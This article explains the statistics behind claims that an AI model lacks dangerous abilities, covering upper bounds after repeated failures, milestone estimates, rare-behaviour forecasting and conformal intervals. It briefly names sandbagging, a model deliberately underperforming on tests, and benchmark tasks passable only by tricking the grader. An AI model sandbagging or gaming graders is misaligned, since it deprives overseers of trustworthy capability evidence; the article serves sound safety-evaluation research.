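# Prediction intervals and safety margins for claims that an AI model will still fail

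## What a claim that a model will still fail has to cover

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. If the model fails those tests, often with a score of zero, the company can argue that release is safe because the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Researchers call this an inability argument. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) observed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments.

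An agent is a language model that can run commands and use software tools on its own. If testers give an agent a dangerous task, such as taking over a server in a simulated network, and it fails ten times out of ten, the company can claim less about that agent than most people would guess. It can claim nothing about the agent's successors in six months unless someone adds a forecast.

### The inability argument and its margin

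*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument's standard form. A safety case is a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting, and several British industries already use the method. The inability version for AI depends on the following claims. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the catastrophe if the model were unrestricted. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the listed attacks. The model fails these tasks even after its developers fine-tune it (train it further) on human demonstrations, and fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do. The model will keep failing throughout the deployment window (the period the safety case covers), even as it learns or other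 people modify it. The red team is roughly as good at finding attacks as the people and AI systems it imitates.

Testers observe only that the model fails on the proxy tasks, and they infer the rest of the claim. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. A developer can prove that the ability exists by demonstrating it, but a string of failures may mean that the ability is missing, that the testers wrote poor prompts, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

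For this reason Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the model is far from having the dangerous ability. They imagine a series of increasingly difficult cyber tasks. If the model can do only one of the easier ones, the margin is the gap between that task and an autonomous cyberattack on a real target. They give GPT-2, a language model several generations old by then, as an example of a system with a large margin. The margin has to allow for better scaffolding, among other things, because new scaffolding (the software people build around a model to give it tools or a better way of working) can raise performance long after testing ends.

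Ideally, they add, developers would measure dangerous abilities on a continuous scale so that they can track the margin. A score of zero doesn't show the margin, because a model that can almost do the task gets the same score as one that is nowhere near. Easier versions of the task can separate the two, and so can estimates from partial progress, such as Google DeepMind's estimate for a task its models never completed.

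*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. It begins with the easiest routes to harm, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. In one route, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The model must not lift the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so the danger line is defined by human performance. In this template, the dangerous score on the proxy tasks is therefore higher than the score at which a model first completes a task that models had only failed. Experiments with people, or expert judgement, have to establish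 how much higher.

The template also has a margin, which Goemans and colleagues call "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds". It is meant to account for attackers who may know better prompting methods than the evaluators or have better training data, but they do not say how conservative the thresholds should be. They deliberately stated the overall risk threshold in words, because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably and a number would suggest a rigour that the field lacks. They also treat each claim in the chain as true or false, and leave probabilities for later research. Balesni and colleagues write risk as a product of probabilities to keep the reasoning in order, but warn that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

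That caution seems right for the whole chain from a test score to a catastrophe, but it is less convincing for the links nearest the test. Elementary statistics can show how often the agent could be succeeding, given ten failures. Without that figure, somebody who calls a threshold conservative can't tell when it isn't.

### What ten failures allow

If the agent succeeds on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1−p)^10. If p were 50%, that would happen in about one in a thousand ten-run tests, so ten failures more or less rule out a 50% success rate. If p were 5%, ten straight failures would happen 60% of the time.

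The upper bound is the value of p at which the record becomes just too unlikely to accept. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the condition after n failures is (1−p)^n = 0.05, and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied. If every run fails, the upper bound on the success rate is 25.9% for 10 runs, 7.2% for 40 and about 1% for 300. An agent that fails all ten runs could therefore still have a true success rate of one in four.

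The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1−p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 30%, 7.5% and 1% for the same three cases, and the approximation is good enough above about thirty runs.

The formula can also give the number of runs needed to show that a rate is below a chosen limit. In Carter and Woolson's example, the cancer drug cisplatin causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. To show with 90% confidence that an added therapy brings the rate below 31%, an investigator needs seven patients, none of whom loses hearing. Similarly, to show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs that all fail. For a rate below 0.1%, the number is 2,995. Running this many tests is expensive when each one takes hours of computing.

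These rates are per attempt and are easy to confuse with the risk of a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk, but they mean the chance of a catastrophe during the whole deployment window, when many people may be trying to cause one. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Safety tests usually contain many tasks, and this loosens the bound further. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, bound the highest probability among the things that never appeared in a sample, such as mutations, species or side effects. For M candidates and n samples, the simple bound at 95% confidence is ln(M/0.05)/n. For a suite of 20 dangerous tasks with 40 runs each, it is 15%, twice the rule-of-three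 figure for one task. M has to be the number of tasks in the whole suite. If a tester counts only the tasks that the agent always failed, M depends on the results, and the stated confidence is too high. Colombi and colleagues find tighter bounds that use the pattern of successes elsewhere in the sample, but they also prove that some logarithmic dependence on the number of unseen candidates is unavoidable.

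### Weak elicitation, and growth before the next test

When a trial reports that a drug produced no side effects, medical reviewers who follow the framework in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were, how many patients the trial included, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI tests. The number of patients corresponds to the number of runs, which the upper bound already accounts for.

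Thoroughness corresponds to elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. More runs do not make up for weak elicitation. Three hundred failures with a poor prompt only bound the agent's success rate with that prompt, and an attacker could write a better one. Goemans and colleagues make the required effort depend on the attacker. If the attacker is skilled, evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they know of nothing else that would predictably bring a large gain. Even then, a state's intelligence service may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train the model on. Balesni and colleagues say evaluators can either get close to the model's best possible performance or know how to extrapolate to it from the observed score, for instance by using the record of how much elicitation methods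 have improved.

The length of a trial corresponds to the assessment interval, which is the time or added training between one full assessment and the next. During that interval, the released model can improve as users find better scaffolding or its weights learn from new data, and the developer can train a new model. For the released model, Clymer and colleagues suggest either continuous monitoring or a forecast with a comfortable margin, made for example by extrapolating the relation between training compute and ability. Monitoring helps only if the developer has kept the weights secure and can withdraw the model. For new models, Balesni and colleagues suggest testing at regular steps of general capability instead of at fixed dates. If a new architecture increases capability by more than the expected step, developers should test additional models with different amounts of compute to fill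 the gap. This works only if abilities scale predictably enough, which Balesni and colleagues list as an assumption. METR's time horizons, which track the length of task that models can complete, are one measure of the growth a margin must cover.

It helps to put all three uncertainties on one scale. The natural one for small success rates is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large as a rise from 1% to about 9%, whereas in percentage points the first looks like almost nothing. The condition for an inability claim is then

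log-odds of the upper bound + elicitation gain + growth < log-odds of the tolerance,

where the tolerance is the highest success rate that the decision-maker will accept. This sum is an explanatory device and not a published standard. A raw score of zero has no place on the scale, since its log-odds are minus infinity, but the upper bound after n zeros does have one. The table takes a tolerance of 10%, whose log-odds are −2.20, and shows by what factor the odds of success could still grow, from elicitation and later progress together, before the bound reaches it.

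| Runs, all failed | Upper bound (95%) | Log-odds of the bound | Growth in odds that still fits under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | −1.05 | none, the bound is already above 10% |
| 40 | 7.2% | −2.55 | 1.4-fold |
| 100 | 3.0% | −3.49 | 3.7-fold |
| 300 | 1.0% | −4.60 | 11-fold |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | −6.91 | 111-fold |

Suppose, for illustration, that better elicitation would triple the odds of success and that six months of progress would triple them again. The upper bound on the success rate is then 8.3% after 300 failures, just inside the tolerance, and 21.5% after 100. Ten failures are too few to support the claim at this tolerance even for today's agent, with no allowance for better elicitation or progress.

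Adding the three terms assumes that a better prompt shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever the agent starts, which may be false for a task that needs one missing skill. If a developer uses a 95% upper bound for each term, all three bounds hold together with at least 85% confidence. If the developer uses a 95% bound for the runs and best guesses for the other two terms, the total has no stated confidence. The margins in Anthropic's policy and the EU Code of Practice are attempts to write such an allowance into rules.

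### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

The 25.9% is one end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate, which is fixed but cannot be observed directly. Over many tests, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. A prediction interval is instead meant to contain a future result with a stated probability. Someone who has rolled a die thousands of times knows the average almost exactly, but still cannot predict the next roll more narrowly than one to six.

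If an agent has failed all ten of its test runs, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it succeeds in the next run at 1/12, or about 8%, and the chance of at least one success in ten more runs at 48%. The rule assumes that, before testing, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. That is surely too optimistic for an agent whose predecessors all failed as well, and a more sceptical assumption lowers both figures, but ten runs are too few to settle which assumption is right.

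To predict a successor's score, forecasters normally fit a curve through the scores of earlier models and extend it. With a straight line through k models, the uncertainty about the line itself at a future date is s·√(1/k + d²/S). Here s is the typical scatter of models around the line, d is the distance from the average date of the past models to the forecast date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the past dates from that average. The uncertainty about the next model's score is s·√(1 + 1/k + d²/S). The extra 1 under the root is the new model's own scatter, which more past data cannot remove. With twelve evenly spaced models and a forecast two steps past the last one, the uncertainty is 0.69s for the line and 1.22s for the next model's score. A safety claim about the next model should use the larger value, so a chart that shades only the uncertainty of the fitted line understates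 the uncertainty that matters for the claim.

Both formulas assume that the line stays straight. The test of a forecasting method is therefore its coverage, the share of its intervals that turned out to contain the true result. If every past model scored zero, there is no slope to fit and no scatter to measure, so a forecast of the first success has to rely on easier tasks or partial credit.

### Two records of zeros from 2026

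The upper bound counts every failure equally, which assumes that each run was a fair attempt at a task that somebody could complete. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, released a run-by-run record in which that mostly holds. The agent uses Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, to fix reported faults in public Python projects so that hidden tests pass. In 93% of the unsolved runs on Nguyen's workstation, the agent submitted a patch that failed the tests, and the time limit stopped it in only 0.4%.

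Nguyen ran the unchanged agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It solved 10 tasks every time and never solved 83. Two modified versions of the agent then ran four times each on every task. Together they solved 7 of the 83 at least once, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs on those tasks. The other 76 remained unsolved after all sixteen runs.

Nguyen argues that the first successes on seven tasks don't show that the agent improved. An agent that solves a task in one run out of ten will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time, so with this few runs, some first successes would come late even if the agent had not changed.

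The same record shows how loose the bound for a single task is. Eight failures with no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to 31%. If the rate had been 10% on all 83 tasks, the further runs should have produced about 66 successes. There were 10, an average rate of 1.5%, so the rates for most of the 83 tasks must be well below 10%. A developer could reasonably use that kind of pooled evidence to argue that when no run succeeds on a similar task, the true success rate is probably close to zero. The argument is weaker when one particular task is the dangerous one, because that task may be among the exceptions. Nguyen's record also covers only one agent on one source of tasks.

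A recorded failure does not always come from a fair attempt at the task. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited the production record of the third version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark on which agents work in a computer's command line. The record covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. No agent ever passed 125 of the tasks in an ordinary run, meaning one without instructions to cheat. Checks on those 125 found 14 where the task author's own reference solution failed, 8 where infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures, and 4 that could be passed only by tricking the program that grades the answers. For another 21, the archive held too little evidence that anyone could solve the task as shipped. The paper calls the remaining 78 certified-unsolved candidates.

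Two of the 125 tasks show the difference. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times, often after producing hundreds of thousands of tokens of work, and the reference solution passes. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent did any substantial work. Entering 18 failures into the formula would give an upper bound of 15%, but the correct number of runs to enter is zero, which gives a bound of 100%.

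A broken task wastes an item in a benchmark, but it is worse in a safety argument. The score would stay at zero however much the model improved, which would look like a very wide safety margin.

Even for the 78 tasks, the strength of the evidence varies. The reference solution ran only once for 53 of them, and only 25 have at least two successful reference runs. The audit relied partly on automated judges, whose majority verdict agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 contested trials, though moving the infrastructure threshold affected only one to three tasks. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also warn that a working reference solution does not show that the agents failed at the hard part. Some agents spent most of their effort on setup and installing software, and where the auditors could not tell from the logs what stopped an agent, they left the case unresolved. In an inability argument, such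 a failure belongs with weak elicitation, since the agent may have needed only a better-prepared environment.

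## Google DeepMind's estimate for a task its models never completed

When an agent always gets stuck early in a task, rerunning the whole task mostly produces another failure. Testers can learn more by starting the agent partway through, from a prepared state. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used this idea to make a numerical estimate in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their tests of Google's Gemini 1.0 models included self-proliferation, which covers tasks such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources.

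One of the tasks, "Implement paper", has four steps. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each tried every step ten times unaided and failed all forty attempts. Phuong and colleagues still reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed. Supporting that bound with complete runs alone would take about 10,000 of them, all failures.

### How the milestone method works

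The tester first divides the task into milestones, which are subtasks that the agent must finish in a fixed order. In a task about setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the milestones were to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. The tester then prepares a starting state for each milestone, in which a person has already done the earlier steps correctly, and runs the agent ten times from each state. The estimate for the whole task is a product:

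P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the chance that the agent passes a milestone once it has passed the one before.

This method can estimate small probabilities with relatively few runs. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts. Four hundred complete runs would produce no successes 96% of the time. If the tester instead runs each step a hundred times, the agent passes each about ten times, and the product of the four pass rates is usually within a factor of two of the true probability. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compares the method to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate small failure probabilities. Counting the milestones an agent reaches also measures its progress when every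 full attempt fails, and evaluators later used such a count to track models through a 32-step simulated network attack.

If the agent fails every run at some step, the product of the steps' estimated success rates is zero, which is useless as an upper bound. Phuong and colleagues therefore put a uniform prior on each step's success rate, as in Laplace's rule of succession, and treated the steps as independent.

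### Forty failures, counted two ways

After ten failures at one step, the uniform prior becomes a distribution with a mean of 1/12 and a 97.5th percentile of 28.5%. Multiplying the means for the four steps gives a mean of (1/12)⁴, or 1 in 20,736, for the whole task. The reported figure, below 1 in 2,700, is the 97.5th percentile of the product. It is higher than the mean because all four rates could be high at once, though that is improbable if they are independent.

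If forty complete runs had failed and the tester had put the same uniform prior on the whole task, the 97.5% bound would be 8.6%, more than 200 times as high. Both calculations use forty failures, so the whole difference comes from assumptions.

The most important assumption is independence. If the agent's success depends on one hidden factor, such as whether the user knows a particular way of prompting it, the agent passes all four steps when the factor is present and none when it is absent. The chance of finishing the task then equals the chance of passing one step, and the tester learns no more from forty failures at separate steps than from forty failed complete runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from reliability engineering that holds for any dependence of this sort. For the forty failures, it gives a bound of ln(40)/40,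 or 9.2%, which removes the advantage of using milestones.

The product also counts only one route through the task. In Phuong and colleagues' "Build product" task, signing up for an online data service comes before installing a web framework, although an agent could do these in either order. For another task, in which the agent has to write a computer worm, they said it was hard to define milestones at all.

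The prepared states add another uncertainty. An agent that starts at the third step works from a person's files, notes and plan instead of those it would have made in getting there itself. It might do better because the human work is tidy, or worse because it doesn't know why the person did things that way. The ten runs cannot show which.

The tester also decides how many steps to divide the task into. If Phuong and colleagues had used eight steps and run the agent five times at each, forty failures would have given a mean of (1/7)⁸, or about 1 in 5.8 million. That is a fair inference if each step is a separate obstacle. But one missing skill, such as operating a web browser, could cause all forty failures. A successor that acquires the skill would then pass all eight steps at about the same time, and testers could not have foreseen this from its predecessor's tiny estimate.

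### Expert help, measured in bits

For steps that the agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues also used a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the tester samples N possible continuations and sorts them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more the agent depends on help.

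If the expert picks the continuation in position i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i+1)) bits of help. This corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to one over all positions, so they form a probability distribution. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the probabilities of all the expert's choices.

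The method counts one bit per choice even when an agent's first suggestion is always right, so a perfect agent's estimated chance of success over ten choices is 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues use this to show that no formula can convert bits into a success rate. If trivial steps, such as printing a line of text, are added to the end of an easy task, each one adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same score as a hard one.

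### Testing the methods where the success rate is known

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten small tasks that agents could complete often enough for the researchers to measure the true success rate from complete runs. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o or its older GPT-3.5. The tasks involved writing scripts, processing data and solving puzzles, and the researchers picked them because each step depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and took 100 samples at each milestone. They were more careful than Phuong and colleagues in one respect, because they started later milestones from states the agent had reached in successful runs instead of from a human solution.

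They first counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in the right order. Under this rule, nine of the ten true rates fell within the 97.5% interval of the milestone estimate. The exception was "agent script", which requires the agent to modify a small program, run it and modify it again. The upper end of its interval was 0.3%, but the agent succeeded in 1 of 100 runs. This is weak evidence of a fault, because a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

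They then counted only the final answer, which is what matters to someone worried about a dangerous task. Seven of the ten true rates now fell outside the interval, all seven above it. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestones | Success rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Milestone 97.5% bound | Best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
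| Fibonacci square | 3 | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

Some of these misses are too small to measure reliably with 100 runs. The rate for "Collatz sequence" is less than one point above its bound, and a task about a marathon runner's pace missed by less than two points. The misses on "freon volume" and "scavenger hunt" are larger. On those tasks, the agent gave the right final answer in a third of all runs without having submitted the right value at every milestone in order. The milestone method assumes such runs cannot happen.

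The worst miss in relative terms was again on "agent script", the only task in the set where success was rare, and so the closest to the case a safety argument is about. The agent succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, and the upper bound was 0.3%. Even allowing for luck in the 100 runs, the true rate was probably at least 0.6%, twice the bound. This is one task with an old model, and it can't show how far off the figure of 1 in 2,700 might be. Nobody has tested the method at rates that low, because that would take too many of the complete runs the method is meant to avoid.

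Best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and showed little correlation with the true rates. In "double then double", the agent only has to submit the number 1, double it and submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. It succeeded in 96% of runs, but best-of-N put the chance at 0.4%, almost exactly 1/256, which is the formula's penalty for eight first choices in a row. The experiment was small, with three guided runs per task and 16 continuations at each step, but more runs wouldn't shrink a penalty built into the formula.

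Both errors are dangerous because a developer who used either number as the upper bound in an inability argument would claim more safety than the agent's record supported. Højmark and colleagues still think milestones reduce noise and suggest borrowing other techniques for rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling. In that method, the tester runs many copies of a process at once, duplicates the ones that make progress, drops others, and tracks how much each copy should count.

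### What a failed attempt erases

The 1 in 2,700 figure is for one complete attempt. An attacker would try many times, and the risk over a campaign depends on what happens after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated this risk at two extremes for a task with k steps and a budget of B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, as when an alarm locks an intruder out of a network. Under full retention, the agent keeps every step it has passed, as when a programmer saves working code before starting on the next part.

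If the agent passes every step with the same small probability p, the chance of finishing is approximately

- B·p^k under full reset,
- (B·p)^k / k! under full retention.

Under full reset the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a run could end at about B places in the campaign, and each run has probability p^k, so the risk is about Bp^k. Under retention the k successes can fall anywhere. The k attempts can be chosen from B in about B^k/k! ways, and each choice has probability p^k, so the risk is about (Bp)^k/k!. Doubling the attacker's budget for a four-step task therefore doubles the risk under reset and multiplies it by 16 under retention. Both approximations need a large budget and a risk that is still small.

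The paper applies this to the "Implement paper" record, with a tolerated risk of 1% and a confidence of 97.5%. The highest common step probability consistent with forty zeros is p = 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%, and its fourth power is about 0.00006. Under full reset, a run of four can end in B−3 places, so the risk is at most (B−3) × 0.00006. This short proof keeps the risk below 1% for budgets up to B = 169. A longer, computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185, because a failed run sometimes uses more than one attempt, which leaves fewer chances to start again. At 186 the risk exceeds 1%.

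Under full retention, the same record covers only 10 attempts. The approximation above is too crude for so few attempts (it would give a risk of 2.5%), so the paper uses an exact calculation. The probability of four or more successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and above 1% in 11.

More testing does not close this gap. The table shows the certified budgets at the same risk and confidence, using the simpler proof for full reset.

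| Steps | Failed runs at each step | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Going from ten to forty runs per step multiplies the covered budget by more than 200 under reset but by less than four under retention. To cover a million attempts on a four-step task with a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 1,200 failures under reset and 16 million under retention. Real tasks save progress at some steps and lose it at others, so they lie between these extremes. Retention seems much more realistic for a task like implementing a paper, where finished code stays on disk and a patient user can keep copies, so the forty failures are a weak basis for any claim about repeated use.

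The result also depends on the choice of statistics. The paper's full-reset calculation covers 166 complete attempts. If the chance per attempt is instead set at Phuong and colleagues' bound of 1 in 2,700, the risk reaches 1% after 27 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't compare their results with that bound, because it describes what to believe given uniform priors, while theirs limits how often a testing procedure would wrongly certify a dangerous agent.

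Even the figure of ten attempts depends on conditions that the forty runs cannot check. The agent must have no other route and be unable to skip a step. Its chance at the next step must also never be higher than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the campaign, and it isn't enough for this to hold on average. If one campaign in ten succeeds at everything because of some common cause, a tester would measure a 10% success rate at each of two steps and expect both to succeed 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. An agent that learns from its failures also breaks the condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present the result as a conditional calculation and state that it is not a finding about the Gemini models.

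### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Another method estimates the probability of an outcome that never occurred in testing, and it needs no milestones. A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer, including answers that never appear in a test. If a tester can measure the probability of the answer being tested for on each question, even a test with only failures yields small positive numbers, and the tester can extrapolate from the largest of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to predict whether a model that gives no dangerous answer to a few hundred queries will give one when it receives many thousands.

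Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, the largest values in a big sample often follow a simple law. In the version they use, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will produce the behaviour about 10% of the time.

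In practice they take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, compute the score ψ = −log(−log p) for each, and fit the line

−log n = a·ψ + b,

where n means that one query in n scores at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast.

To test the forecast, the researchers had a version of Anthropic's Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their two base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, against 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on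 average, so a developer who adds a tenfold margin would sometimes still be far off. But the forecast was too low only 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method, so it errs on the safe side more often.

For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues did not measure the chance of a useful dangerous answer, because sampling enough answers to find one would have cost too much. They used the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a key word in it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replaced this proxy with an estimate of the real quantity. They alter the model's internal activations so that it is more willing to give harmful answers, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

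estimate = average of [p(original) / p(altered)] over the harmful answers, counting harmless ones as zero.

If the altered model is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a successful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. This weighting is called importance sampling, and it makes the estimate unbiased. Højmark and colleagues analysed best-of-N as a faulty version of it that uses 1/(i(i+1)) in place of the correct weight. Angell and colleagues report that about 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴, and that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

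A model's single answer to a request is weak evidence of how it will respond over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when only its most likely answer to each was counted. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Wording mattered even more. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for the riskiest of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, so a tester who had only the original wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 300 million.

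Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions matched well. Their test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because they used 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the other 70%, extrapolating little more than twofold, while Jones and colleagues had extrapolated up to 900-fold. Because the split was random, nearly every unseen query was also a rewording of one in the test set. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm, and the experiments so far cover only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering.

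Another reason neither method could simply replace the milestones in "Implement paper" is that both were built for a model that can give the dangerous answer but usually refuses. The altered model refuses less often, but none of these experiments show that altering a model can give it a skill it lacks. If an agent fails a long task because it cannot do it, there may be no altered version that succeeds often enough to sample from, and no fixed sentence whose probability can stand for the probability of success.

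## Forecasts of when small models first succeed, with intervals that were checked

When sampling gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate from, they can look inside the model during training for a component that forms before the ability does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for one simple ability in very small language models. The preprint gives an interval for each forecast and measures how often those intervals contained the actual outcome, which few forecasts of AI abilities have done.

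### The ability, the precursor and the alarm

The ability is completing a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again later, the model predicts B. (Tokens are the words or word pieces that a language model reads.) According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research articles, two attention heads, which are components that pick out which earlier tokens to take information from, do this together. A "previous-token head" gives each token information about the one before it, and an "induction head" in a later layer uses that information to find where A occurred before and copy what came next. Because the induction head depends on the previous-token head, the previous-token head is a natural precursor, and a single-layer model cannot form an induction head.

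Howe trained 45 tiny transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had the same two-layer design and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and other random choices. The other fifteen were controls that could not gain the ability, ten because their language contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer.

The alarm goes off when the previous-token score in a model's first layer reaches 0.10. The ability counts as present when the model's advantage in copying repeated sequences reaches 2 nats, a factor of about seven in probability, at two evaluations in a row.

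In the thirty identical runs, the models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm always came first, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. The alarms went off in almost the same order that the models gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977).

Training loss, the prediction error that training reduces, ranked the runs equally well when Howe picked the best threshold in hindsight, but it crossed that threshold only 50 steps before the ability arrived. Howe reports the lead time together with the correlation because a rule that detects the jump while it is happening can rank runs perfectly without giving advance warning.

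### Turning past errors into an interval

Howe builds the intervals with conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes as a way to put rigorous error bounds on any model's predictions with minimal assumptions about the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction.

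The forecaster starts with any forecasting rule, good or bad. Here the rule is that the ability arrives 975 steps after the alarm. The forecaster applies it to n calibration runs that played no part in building the rule, records the size of each error and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If α is the acceptable share of misses, the half-width of the interval is the error in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

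where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new run is the forecast plus or minus that error.

This works if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is as likely as any other. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than the k-th calibration error with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If the rule is poor, the errors are large and the interval is wide, but its coverage is still at least 1 − α.

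Howe calibrated on 15 runs and aimed for 90% coverage. The formula gives k = 15, so the half-width is the largest error among the calibration runs, and the average coverage is 15/16, or 94%. The resulting intervals had a median width of 300 steps. In its final form, the rule puts the arrival between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Without the alarm, an interval covering all thirty runs would have to span 1,750 steps, so the precursor makes the forecast about six times as precise. However, a developer with earlier runs of the same kind could issue the wider interval before training starts.

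An equation in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* also gives a forecast before training, using only the batch size and context size. It gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings, so it cannot distinguish between Howe's thirty runs.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a forecaster might have drawn, so the true coverage from any one set can be below the target. With 15 runs and a 90% target, the true coverage falls below 90% for 21% of calibration sets and below 82% for 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keeps the true coverage between 88% and 92%.

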